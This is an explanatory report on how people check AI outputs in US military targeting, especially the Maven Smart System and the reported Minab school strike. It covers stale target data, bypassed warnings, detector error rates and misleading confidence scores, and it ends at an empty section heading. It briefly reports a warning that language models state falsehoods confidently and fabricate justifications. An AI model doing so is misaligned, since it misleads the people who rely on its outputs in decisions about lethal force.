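# Checking AI Outputs in Military Decision-Making: Human Quality Control and Assurance in Operational Use

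## How AI outputs enter military decisions and what checking them means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in satellite and drone imagery, summarise intelligence reports, propose targets and draft plans. An *AI decision-support system* is software that helps a person with such tasks but leaves the decision to that person. It does not itself release a weapon. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) likewise separates decision support from software that physically controls something, such as a missile's guidance in the last part of its flight. An *output* is anything the system gives a person, from a marked vehicle on a screen to a complete plan. The *reviewer* is whoever examines an output before anyone uses it, whatever that person's rank or job title. The *source data* are the imagery, reports and database entries that an output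 is based on.

The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's count of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. NATO bought its own version in March 2025, according to the defence publisher Janes. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that both sides in the war in Ukraine also use AI to process data and select targets.

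Much of the appeal is speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024 a US Army corps using Maven needed roughly 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing analytical rigour, but the figures it gives cover speed and staffing, not accuracy.

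### One target, from first image to damage report

US forces use deliberate targeting for targets that planners know about and schedule in advance, and dynamic targeting for targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), sets out a single six-phase cycle for both: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission itself and an assessment of the results. The same standards apply to both, but in dynamic targeting staff may know less about the target when they attack it.

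Suppose a commander has made the enemy's missile force a priority, and the proposed target is a warehouse on the edge of a town. The enemy may be storing missiles in the warehouse. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals supply the first evidence. Analysts once had to gather this material from separate systems, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. Maven puts the feeds on one map. In 2024, it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East.

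AI is first used to assess the warehouse at the detection stage. Computer-vision models, which classify objects in images, scan the satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a potential target, in this case a heavy transporter in the warehouse yard. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. Identifying the building as a missile store takes more than a transporter in the yard. Analysts also need other evidence, such as signals from the site or a pattern of deliveries.

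Once staff regard the warehouse as a potential target, they open an electronic target folder under an identification code from a national database. The folder holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on the site, and people at every later stage work from it. An outdated entry can therefore pass through many stages, as preliminary findings suggest happened before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

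During target development, analysts work out what the warehouse does for the enemy, how much its loss would matter and where a weapon would have to hit. Maven helps at this stage too, cross-referencing classified databases with open sources to propose targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. Accounts differ on how much of this work the system's language model does. From late 2024 into the 2026 war with Iran, that model was Anthropic's Claude. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists by category and rank them by importance. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helps to coordinate other models and does not itself recommend targets. The difference matters because reviewers need to know which component produced an output before deciding how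 to test it.

A proposed target can then go through two reviews. *Target vetting* checks whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate. *Validation* checks whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Under the 2018 manual, validation applies to every candidate target, but vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional. The commander requests it for targets at high risk of mischaracterisation or with a possible civilian use, since vetting everything would overload the agencies and take resources from the riskiest cases. An unfavourable vetting result does not bind the commander. A validation board could therefore find that an attack on a missile store would be lawful and useful even though nobody outside the originating team had confirmed that the warehouse still held missiles.

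Staff also check the site against the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools, and trained personnel estimate the likely harm to civilians. Palantir sells software for part of this work. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a June 2025 demonstration in which the program searched a set radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. Users could confirm or reject further signs of civilians that AI had found. The customer chooses the radius and most of the data sets. The search always includes the no-strike list, which can be out of date. A clear result means only that the data sets used showed no civilian site within that radius.

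A military lawyer advises, and the commander approves a prioritised list of targets. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the defence secretary or the president. Maven also supports the approval step, and it ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out the strike by time, distance and fuel. A user can order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen. Afterwards, Klare writes, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If a report wrongly describes the warehouse as intact, that mistake becomes source data for the next list. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI. In an interview about the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she objects more generally that several algorithms, each with its own flaws, feed one another.

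### Detections, summaries and plans

Different outputs along this route need different evidence to show that they are wrong. A *detection* is a claim that a certain kind of object is at a certain place at a certain time. A reviewer can test it against the original image, a later one, or data from a different sensor. But a correct detection may still leave the important question unanswered. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an example from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two of the three men in it. The survivor said that they were farm labourers driving home; the US military rejected his claim of harm. The vehicle's presence is undisputed, but the detection could not settle the dispute over who was inside.

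Text *summaries* need a different kind of check. Officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), far more than any staff could read. Large language models, which generate text from patterns learned in large collections of writing, can condense such material. To check a summary, a reviewer traces each statement back to a document and then looks for what was left out. The second task is harder because nothing in the summary shows what is missing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can state falsehoods with confidence and fabricate justifications for them. The reviewer therefore cannot rely on a confident tone or a plausible explanation.

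There may be no correct answer to check a *recommendation or plan* against. The student guide of the US Joint Targeting School (2017) teaches staffs to ask whether each course of action (a possible way of accomplishing the mission) is feasible and acceptable, to play it through move by move against the enemy's likely reactions, and to compare the options against criteria set by the staff and commander. It also warns them not to turn the comparison into a mathematical equation, which a ranked list from software can closely resemble. The reviewer can verify the distances and fuel figures behind the ranking, but has to judge whether those were the right things to rank by. Some of the uncertainty cannot be removed. Probasco and colleagues compare it to a coin toss, where an observer who has seen a thousand tosses knows a good deal about the coin but still cannot predict the next one.

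All three kinds of output occur well away from targeting. Since July 2026, Marine units have had to enter their operational reports as structured data in a tool inside Maven, where AI combines them into a dashboard for commanders. *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) describes the tool as a replacement for situation reports that units wrote and compiled by hand. If a battalion mistypes its fuel stocks, the error may now mislead several headquarters at once, and readers no longer have the surrounding sentences that might have made them suspicious. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wants to extend the same approach to supply chains. Errors there would take longer to hurt anyone, but a force could still run out of ammunition because it acted on a bad forecast that nobody checked.

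### The vocabulary of error

In an invented example, a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers and 9,900 are ordinary lorries. It marks 90 of the launchers and misses 10. It also mistakenly marks 99 lorries, or one in every hundred.

Each of the 99 lorries is a *false positive*, a report of something that is not there. Each of the 10 missed launchers is a *false negative*. *Precision* is the share of positive reports that are correct, here 90 out of 189, or about 48 percent. A detector that finds nine launchers in ten and wrongly marks only one lorry in a hundred is therefore wrong about more than half of what it marks. This happens because the *base rate*, the share of everything examined that is the thing sought, is only 1 percent. If the same detector searched the same number of vehicles and 10 percent were launchers, it would mark 900 launchers and 90 lorries,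 and its precision would rise to 91 percent.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If software labels 200 detections "90 percent confident" and only 140 (70 percent) prove correct, it is overconfident. The same test works on judgments that an analyst calls "almost certain".

Reviewers can trust AI outputs too much or too little. *Automation bias* means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst might agree when the software labels a fuel tanker a launcher, or overlook a real launcher under netting because the software did not mark it. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting an output that should have been accepted, as when an analyst dismisses a correct detection after seeing the software mistake a bus for a launcher the week before.

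*Quality control* is the inspection of outputs during use to catch errors and measure how common they are. For example, a second analyst might re-examine 50 of the day's 1,000 detections and count the mistakes. *Assurance* is the broader concept of confidence, justified by evidence, that a system and its users perform well enough for a stated purpose. A command that has tested both its detector and its analysts on desert imagery might have assurance for finding launchers in open desert but not in a city. The tested conditions are the system's *operating limits*. Performance can also *drift* after testing because the world, the data or the model has changed. Model changes are a current concern for Maven because the Pentagon barred Anthropic in 2026 and turned to other companies for language models.

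### Why approval is not a check

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with an assurance from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. This establishes who has the authority to decide, but not whether that person has examined the evidence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source on Lavender, a system that at one stage listed 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets. The source spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt that a human added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli military has said that human analysts make the final call on targets, which is compatible with the source's account.

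A more demanding test is whether the reviewer would have rejected the output had it been wrong. If not, the approval was not a check. To pass, the reviewer needs access to the source data, the skill to interpret them and the authority to reject the output. Often the reviewer also needs an *independent check*, which uses different evidence or reasoning and so does not repeat the error it is meant to find. Two officers who read the same target folder on the warehouse have made only one check between them, but ordering a new image of the building would add a second.

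Records matter as well, because without them nobody can learn afterwards which outputs were wrong. A US spokesperson told Airwars that the military had "no way of knowing" whether a February 2024 strike that killed a student in Iraq was among 85 strikes that an official had linked to AI. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's image models until 2026, has since introduced a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label shows that a product came from AI, but not whether anyone has checked it.

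A check must meet several conditions to pass this test. The source data must be current, because a model cannot correct an outdated database entry. The model must represent those data faithfully, and someone must have measured how often it fails to, because otherwise the reviewer cannot know how much to doubt an output. The reviewer must act sensibly on that doubt and combine the output with human intelligence without counting the same evidence twice. This takes time and trained staff with the authority to stop an action. Rules determine whether a command must provide them.

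## Checking the data beneath an output: the Minab school strike

Software can process its source data correctly and still propose the wrong target. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks and gives its exact coordinates, but the building has since become a clinic. A program could look up the entry, rank the building against other targets, pick a suitable missile and plot the flight path, all without error, and the missile would hit the clinic. Testing the program would not reveal the problem, so someone has to check that the entry itself is still correct.

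A better model would not correct outdated data. If 20 of the 1,000 database entries behind a strike list describe a site's former use, even flawless software will give the commander 20 wrong targets.

Something like this appears to have happened in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran. Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Counts of the dead differ. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156, including 120 pupils. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The Associated Press could not establish a complete list of the dead or the number of munitions in its reconstruction of the strike, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in July.

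The Pentagon is not known to have published its investigation as of early December. A general from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November elections. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, and some of it only through outlets relaying other outlets' reporting.

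### From naval base to school

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and the base share one compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022, more walls went up around a neighbouring building that is now a medical clinic.

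The American record did not reflect these changes. People briefed on the preliminary findings said in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, gave Central Command "target coding" that labelled the school building as a military target. Officials have not publicly agreed on what kind of military target they thought it was. CNN's sources described a Revolutionary Guard naval base. One person told the Post that the target list identified the building as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot target in the same area.

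The most direct way to catch the error was to compare an image from before 2015 with a later one, which would have shown a new wall and a separate entrance. In the Semafor report *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) notes that reviewers who looked only at current photographs would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

The age of the images is only part of the explanation. According to earlier New York Times reporting, targeting staff used images that had not been updated for seven years. Images from about 2019 would be too old to show the clinic's walls but recent enough to show the school's wall, entrance and play area. If the seven-year figure is right, staff may have had this evidence but no older image to compare it with, or no reason to compare them.

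Computer vision can do this work by comparing images pixel by pixel for changes. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would normally look over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any with anomalies for such a comparison. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. The procedure starts only when a reviewer notices something odd, but an outdated record makes a changed site look normal. A command could avoid this problem by running the comparison on every planned target.

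A search of public sources would have taken even less effort. Albergotti writes that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Gizmodo cites a Washington Post reporter who observed that colourful murals at the school had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. Albergotti's sources said that analysts either missed the public information or failed to add it to the targeting database, so it is unclear whether anyone searched. Such searches can mislead, because online maps also go out of date and an enemy could label an ammunition store as a school. A match should therefore send the target to an analyst, who can look for other evidence, instead of removing it automatically.

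### A correction in the wrong system

One analyst did notice the change. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg gave the fullest account in June 2026, which a Russian site translated as *Обо всем знали* (2026) and misattributed to The Wall Street Journal. While studying possible future targets in Iran, the analyst saw that a site classified as a naval base now held a school. According to one of Manson's sources, the analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official database from which US forces develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one person that the building looked like a school.

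The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Manson found that at least two other databases in which analysts record what they see in imagery have never been connected to it. Each site in the DIA's target database has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one organisation is responsible for keeping the information under that number current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that for the Minab site this was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA. The same person thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts assigned to the work.

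The DIA plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which uses machine learning and automates more of the updating. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the transition is years behind schedule and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Manson also saw an unpublished Pentagon document on targeting, revised in April 2026. It requires everyone involved to share standardised target intelligence and not to depend on local databases, but states that no single system for sharing it exists.

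A finished MARS might have brought the 2019 note and the target record together, but staff would still have needed a rule for what to do next. When an analyst's note contradicts an official entry, the responsible organisation has to accept or reject the correction, and until it does, anyone who opens the entry needs to see that it is disputed. In July, Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what review follows (Kaine, 2026).

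Linking the databases would not clear the backlog, which is a separate problem. A former senior intelligence official told Manson that in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria were 10 to 20 years out of date, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the system by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets there with new satellite images and other intelligence, which took more than a year.

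Iran's target list was larger. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) draws on a Sky documentary in which a former DIA analyst says the agency was internally required to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The analyst says it had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, updated even those far too slowly, and treated this as acceptable despite repeated warnings. This is one person's allegation, though it fits what Manson's sources said about Syria and North Korea.

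Such a backlog can form even if nobody makes a mistake. For example, a command with 3,000 developed targets and a three-year limit has to revalidate 1,000 a year, or about four every working day, before adding any new ones. If its analysts revalidate only two a day, half the list will be overdue after three years.

### Reviews that left the error in place

Staff examined the Minab site repeatedly in the years after 2019 but did not correct the target database, according to Manson. Kaine's letter describes the school as having been "revalidated" during this time. These reviews do not seem to have brought in new evidence.

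This complicates the simplest check on stale data, the date of last verification. Suppose the warehouse folder from the earlier example is marked "reviewed January 2026", but the reviewer only reread the folder, and its newest image dates from 2019. The information is then seven years old. A reviewer needs to see both the date someone last looked at the entry and the date of the newest evidence that person used. If only the review date changes, each review makes the entry look more reliable without making it more reliable. It is not publicly known whether the reviews of the Minab site updated any date in its record.

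*US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The warnings were built into the platform that staff use to develop targets. Commanders put the targets on the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about the report.

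If the sources are right, one check worked as intended, but commanders set its warning aside to keep to the schedule. Linking the databases would have fixed the failure to pass on the 2019 note, but it would not have stopped commanders from setting aside a warning they had received.

The commanders' choice is easier to understand, if not to defend, because such a warning means only that nobody has confirmed an entry recently. The entry may still be right, since most naval bases remain naval bases. If a large share of the entries for Iran were overdue, as the former DIA analyst alleges, the warning would have appeared on many of the targets and done little to single out the school. Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began, but they could have started with the sites where a mistake would do most harm, such as buildings next to housing or on the edge of a compound. Commanders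 could have held back the ones the analysts had not reached. Holding back a target on the first day of a war means giving up some of the advantage of surprise, but a building that had been on file for more than a decade would probably still have been there to strike later.

Target vetting would have addressed the problem directly, but the public record is unclear on whether it took place. Although Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, The Decoder notes that nobody has established whether this review included the optional vetting process. A former senior intelligence official said it was unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting before strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. Even a completed vetting would have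 missed the error if the vetters had worked from the existing entry without seeking new evidence or coming across the 2019 note.

A search of the no-strike list, the register of protected sites, could also have stopped the strike if somebody had recorded the school on it correctly. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that staff knew the list was out of date and that work on updating it stopped after staff cuts under Hegseth. Central Command's spokesman denied that the command had only one person on this work but gave no further details, citing the investigation.

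In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the reported use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also says the targeting profession withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and recalls that by 2017 it was already hard to find people to do the work.

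### How far AI was to blame

Critics suspected AI within days of the strike. In March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed the analysts who gather intelligence and compile target lists. The base was a fixed site that planners would have selected in advance, probably from a list built up over decades. These sources said AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official also warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and would have been surprised if the site had not been on an older list.

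The dates support them on the origin of the error. The school had its own wall and entrance by early 2016, and the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017. The classification was therefore wrong before Maven existed, so an AI model need not have caused the error.

It is harder to establish what happened in the weeks before the strike. The Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. According to The Decoder, Maven and Claude together suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Planners added hundreds of locations shortly before the war, and it is unclear whether the school was among them. Maven could have proposed the site, ranked it after people had chosen it, or only displayed it.

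Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts can, and because even an internet search could have prevented the strike. That depends on what the software searches. A system with access to business listings and a series of satellite images might well have found the school, but one that looked up the site in the official database would have found a military facility, as the analysts did.

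Later reporting gave AI a larger share of the blame. In September, Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026), from an Afghan news agency, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's internal investigation had found a series of failures, including old information that still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In October, Crust News, a site openly hostile to the Trump administration, relayed a further Bloomberg report that the unreleased investigation attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. The finding about AI is significant because it comes from an official inquiry rather than outside critics, but the account is second-hand and does not specify who relied on which AI function, or for what.

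Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that human commanders decide on strikes. This and the reported finding of "overreliance" can both be true, because software can influence people's selections by presenting a site with coordinates and a priority already attached. On such a screen, a target based on last week's imagery may look much like one based on a label from before 2015. If reviewers assume that somebody has verified a target because it is on the list, they are relying on the system for a check that it never performed. This is one possible meaning of "overreliance", but the public evidence does not show that the investigators meant this.

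Woodcock and Dorsey argue that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow. In their view, AI carried faulty intelligence into operations at unprecedented speed, though it did not necessarily create that intelligence, and combined interfaces made it harder for staff to see where the data came from or how old they were. The pauses in a slower process gave people time to question the data. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, agrees that AI magnifies the effects of bad data but blames the way the Pentagon designed its decision process. She argues that the military already had the tools to use AI responsibly but lacked the commitment to do so.

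The two positions imply different remedies. If the speed of AI prevented verification, commands should limit how many targets they process. If the process was at fault, they could keep the speed and require fresh evidence for each target. The reported bypassing of warnings supports Crootof's position, since people made that decision and could have made another. But Woodcock and Dorsey would also predict the haste that the sources describe from a system that can fill a strike list faster than analysts can update the records behind it. Maven's logs could help settle the matter, since they might show when the site entered the strike list, whether software or a person put it there, and which images the reviewers opened before approving it.

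### What Central Command changed, and what it could not

After a strike, US forces assess the battle damage in up to three stages. The first two ask basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. Cohen reports that these were complete within a week of the Minab strike and indicated that the US was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources said that this stage almost always follows a notable strike, but that nobody had ordered it by early July. They also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews, although the contents could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes to avoid similar mistakes. A US official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same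 time, but one of the sources disagreed.

Central Command did change its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, describes dozens of changes to Maven by the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command has added more open-source intelligence to show civilian activity around potential targets, and has strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

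These measures closely match what went wrong. More open-source material could have revealed the business listings or the murals. A routine search for inconsistencies would remove the weakness of the earlier image comparison, which depended on a reviewer's suspicion. The refresh procedures address the problem of old imagery. It is unclear how well any of this works, because no public figures show how many anomalies the software flags, how many of those are real, or how many outdated entries it still misses. A tool that flags too much would leave reviewers with more warnings than they have time to follow up, as reportedly happened in February. A command that bypassed earlier warnings can also bypass these, unless an unresolved flag blocks approval.

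The new functions also need independent evidence, such as a new satellite image or a local business listing. A summary based on the official entry will only repeat it.

Maven cannot independently correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases, as The Yeshiva World notes, and this is the most important limit. Suppose Maven flags a listed command post in another town because public maps show a clinic there. An analyst confirms the clinic, and the planners drop the target. The authoritative entry still describes a command post, so a planner at a different headquarters, or the same one a year later, could target the site again. To prevent this, the analyst has to report the error to the organisation responsible for the entry, which then has to correct it, and every system that holds a copy has to be updated. The analyst who spotted the school in 2019 had already done the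 hardest part of this work, but the observation never reached the official entry.

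## How detections, summaries and plans go wrong

A model can produce a wrong output even from up-to-date source data. For example, it might mark a row of school buses as military lorries even if this morning's satellite image shows them clearly. Maven could also go wrong in tasks other than detection. CSIS notes that Palantir's documentation also lists generative AI and AI-enabled planning among the system's basic capabilities.

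Many of these errors come from the way models learn. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares this learning to fitting a curve through points on a graph. Developers choose a flexible mathematical function and adjust it until its results match the known answers in the training data. The curve is usually about right where the points lie close together, but it can go almost anywhere across a wide gap. It still gives a value there, and nothing about that value shows that it is a guess. A detector trained on desert images is working in such a gap when it is used to search snow.

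### Detections in unfamiliar conditions

A computer-vision model receives an image as a grid of numbers that encode the colour of each pixel. It learns from images in which people have marked the objects. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 such images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The model learns whatever distinguished the marked objects in those images, including the colour of the ground behind them. It also learns the labellers' mistakes. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Manson told The Wire China that their work was inconsistent and that some scrawled expletives on the images.

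In Somalia in 2017, algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, an error anyone could spot by looking at the image. A year later in Afghanistan, they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The errors in Ukraine in 2022 were harder to spot. The algorithms could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so staff could not use them to assess battle damage. A reviewer who checks only whether the detection box contains a tank will accept a box around a wreck.

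A model that works well on one terrain can perform badly on another. *Point, click, destroy* reports success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan and 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, Manson says, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They recovered after the Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. That took time, which a force may not have in the first days of a war. Something as small as a drop of sea spray can also interrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera.

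A detection model's boxes look the same in snow as in sand, so reviewers need other ways to tell when conditions may have made the model unreliable. Before considering any single detection, they can compare the season, terrain and sensor with the system's operating limits. A sudden change in the count can also signal a problem. If a model that usually marks 50 vehicles a day marks five after a snowfall, either the vehicles have left or the model can no longer find them. An analyst can find out which by searching part of the raw imagery without the boxes.

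An enemy can also create the unfamiliar conditions on purpose. CSET lists deception among the causes of skewed military data. Camouflage produces false negatives, which leave nothing on the screen for a reviewer to question. Decoys produce false positives, and having another analyst study the same picture adds little because an inflatable launcher is built to look like a real one from above. Thermal images might instead show that the engine is never warm, radar might show too little metal, and a week of images might show that the decoy has left no tracks.

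People miss things too, so their view of an image is not a perfect standard for judging the software. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who spotted a shepherd walking into view just before a US drone strike. The analyst took 40 seconds to notice the man, but when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. A reviewer who sees nobody where the software marks a person should look again before dismissing the detection.

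### Confidence scores that are not probabilities

Detectors usually attach a score to each box, but a score of 94 percent often does not mean a 94 percent chance of being right. Many models compute a raw score for each type of object they can detect, raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divide each result by the sum of the results so that the shares add up to 100 percent.

Suppose a model can label objects only as launchers, tanks or lorries, and it is given an image of a combine harvester. Its raw scores are 4 for launcher, 1 for tank and 0 for lorry. To convert these to percentages, the model raises e to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 58.3. Launcher gets 94 percent, although the chance that the harvester is a launcher is zero. The percentage shows only that "launcher" fitted better than the other two labels.

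Developers can adjust a model's confidence scores to match its actual success rate, or have several models vote and treat disagreement as a warning. Stadelmann and colleagues note that such methods need expertise and extra computing power and are often missing from commercial systems. Even well-adjusted scores can become inaccurate when conditions change, so a reviewer can trust a score as a probability only if someone has recently compared the scores with confirmed results in similar conditions.

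Small error rates also add up over a large site, so a model that scores well on individual images can still give a poor result for a whole airfield. Stadelmann and colleagues take a model that is right on 95 percent of individual images and apply it to an item that needs 30 images to cover. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all 30 results are correct is 0.95^30, or 21.5 percent, so the model will make at least one mistake on 78.5 percent of such items.

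### Why most alarms can be false

The low base rate makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, a detector found 90 of the 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles and wrongly marked 1 percent of the other vehicles, which gave a precision of 48 percent. If it wrongly marks 2 percent instead, it produces 198 false alarms, and its precision falls to 31 percent (90 of 288 detections).

The general formula is:

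precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of real launchers that the detector finds and *f* is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly marks as launchers. When launchers are rare, precision depends far more on *f* than on *s*. Even if the detector found all 100 launchers, its precision would be only 34 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

A second sensor helps much more. Suppose staff check all 288 detections with radar, which confirms 90 percent of the real launchers and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the false alarms. That leaves 81 launchers and about 20 false alarms, so precision rises to 80 percent. But the radar check also rejects nine real launchers, which brings the total missed to 19. The gain depends on the radar and camera making different mistakes. The second check helps little against a decoy with metal plates that fools both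 sensors.

A reviewer can see signs of these errors in the totals but not in a single detection box. For example, a detector might report 288 launchers when the intelligence estimate is that the enemy has about 100.

### Maven's published accuracy

The public figures for Maven are hard to compare because officials rarely explain what they counted. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays an early claim that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. These figures can both be true because a detector can find most of its targets and still raise mostly false alarms. The one in the launcher example finds 90 percent of its targets, but 69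 percent of its alarms are false. The early claim may also have overstated Maven's accuracy.

In the best-known comparison, now dated, Pentagon figures published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These rates don't account for how much ground each can cover. If 1,000 vehicles are spread evenly across an area and the software searches all of it, a 60 percent success rate finds 600. Analysts with an 84 percent rate who have time for only a fifth of the area would find 168. Manson says the Maven team struggled to decide whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

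Newer official figures concern speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 percent (Defense One, 2025). He credited, among other things, continuous work on the models' accuracy and efficiency, but a shorter delay does not show how often the detections are right.

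Manson's reporting suggests that accuracy is still a problem. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a 20-by-20-kilometre sector would contain 4,000. In 2023 the US began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its algorithms can now sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer overall rate, so a command that wants one for its own theatre has to measure it.

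### False statements in summaries

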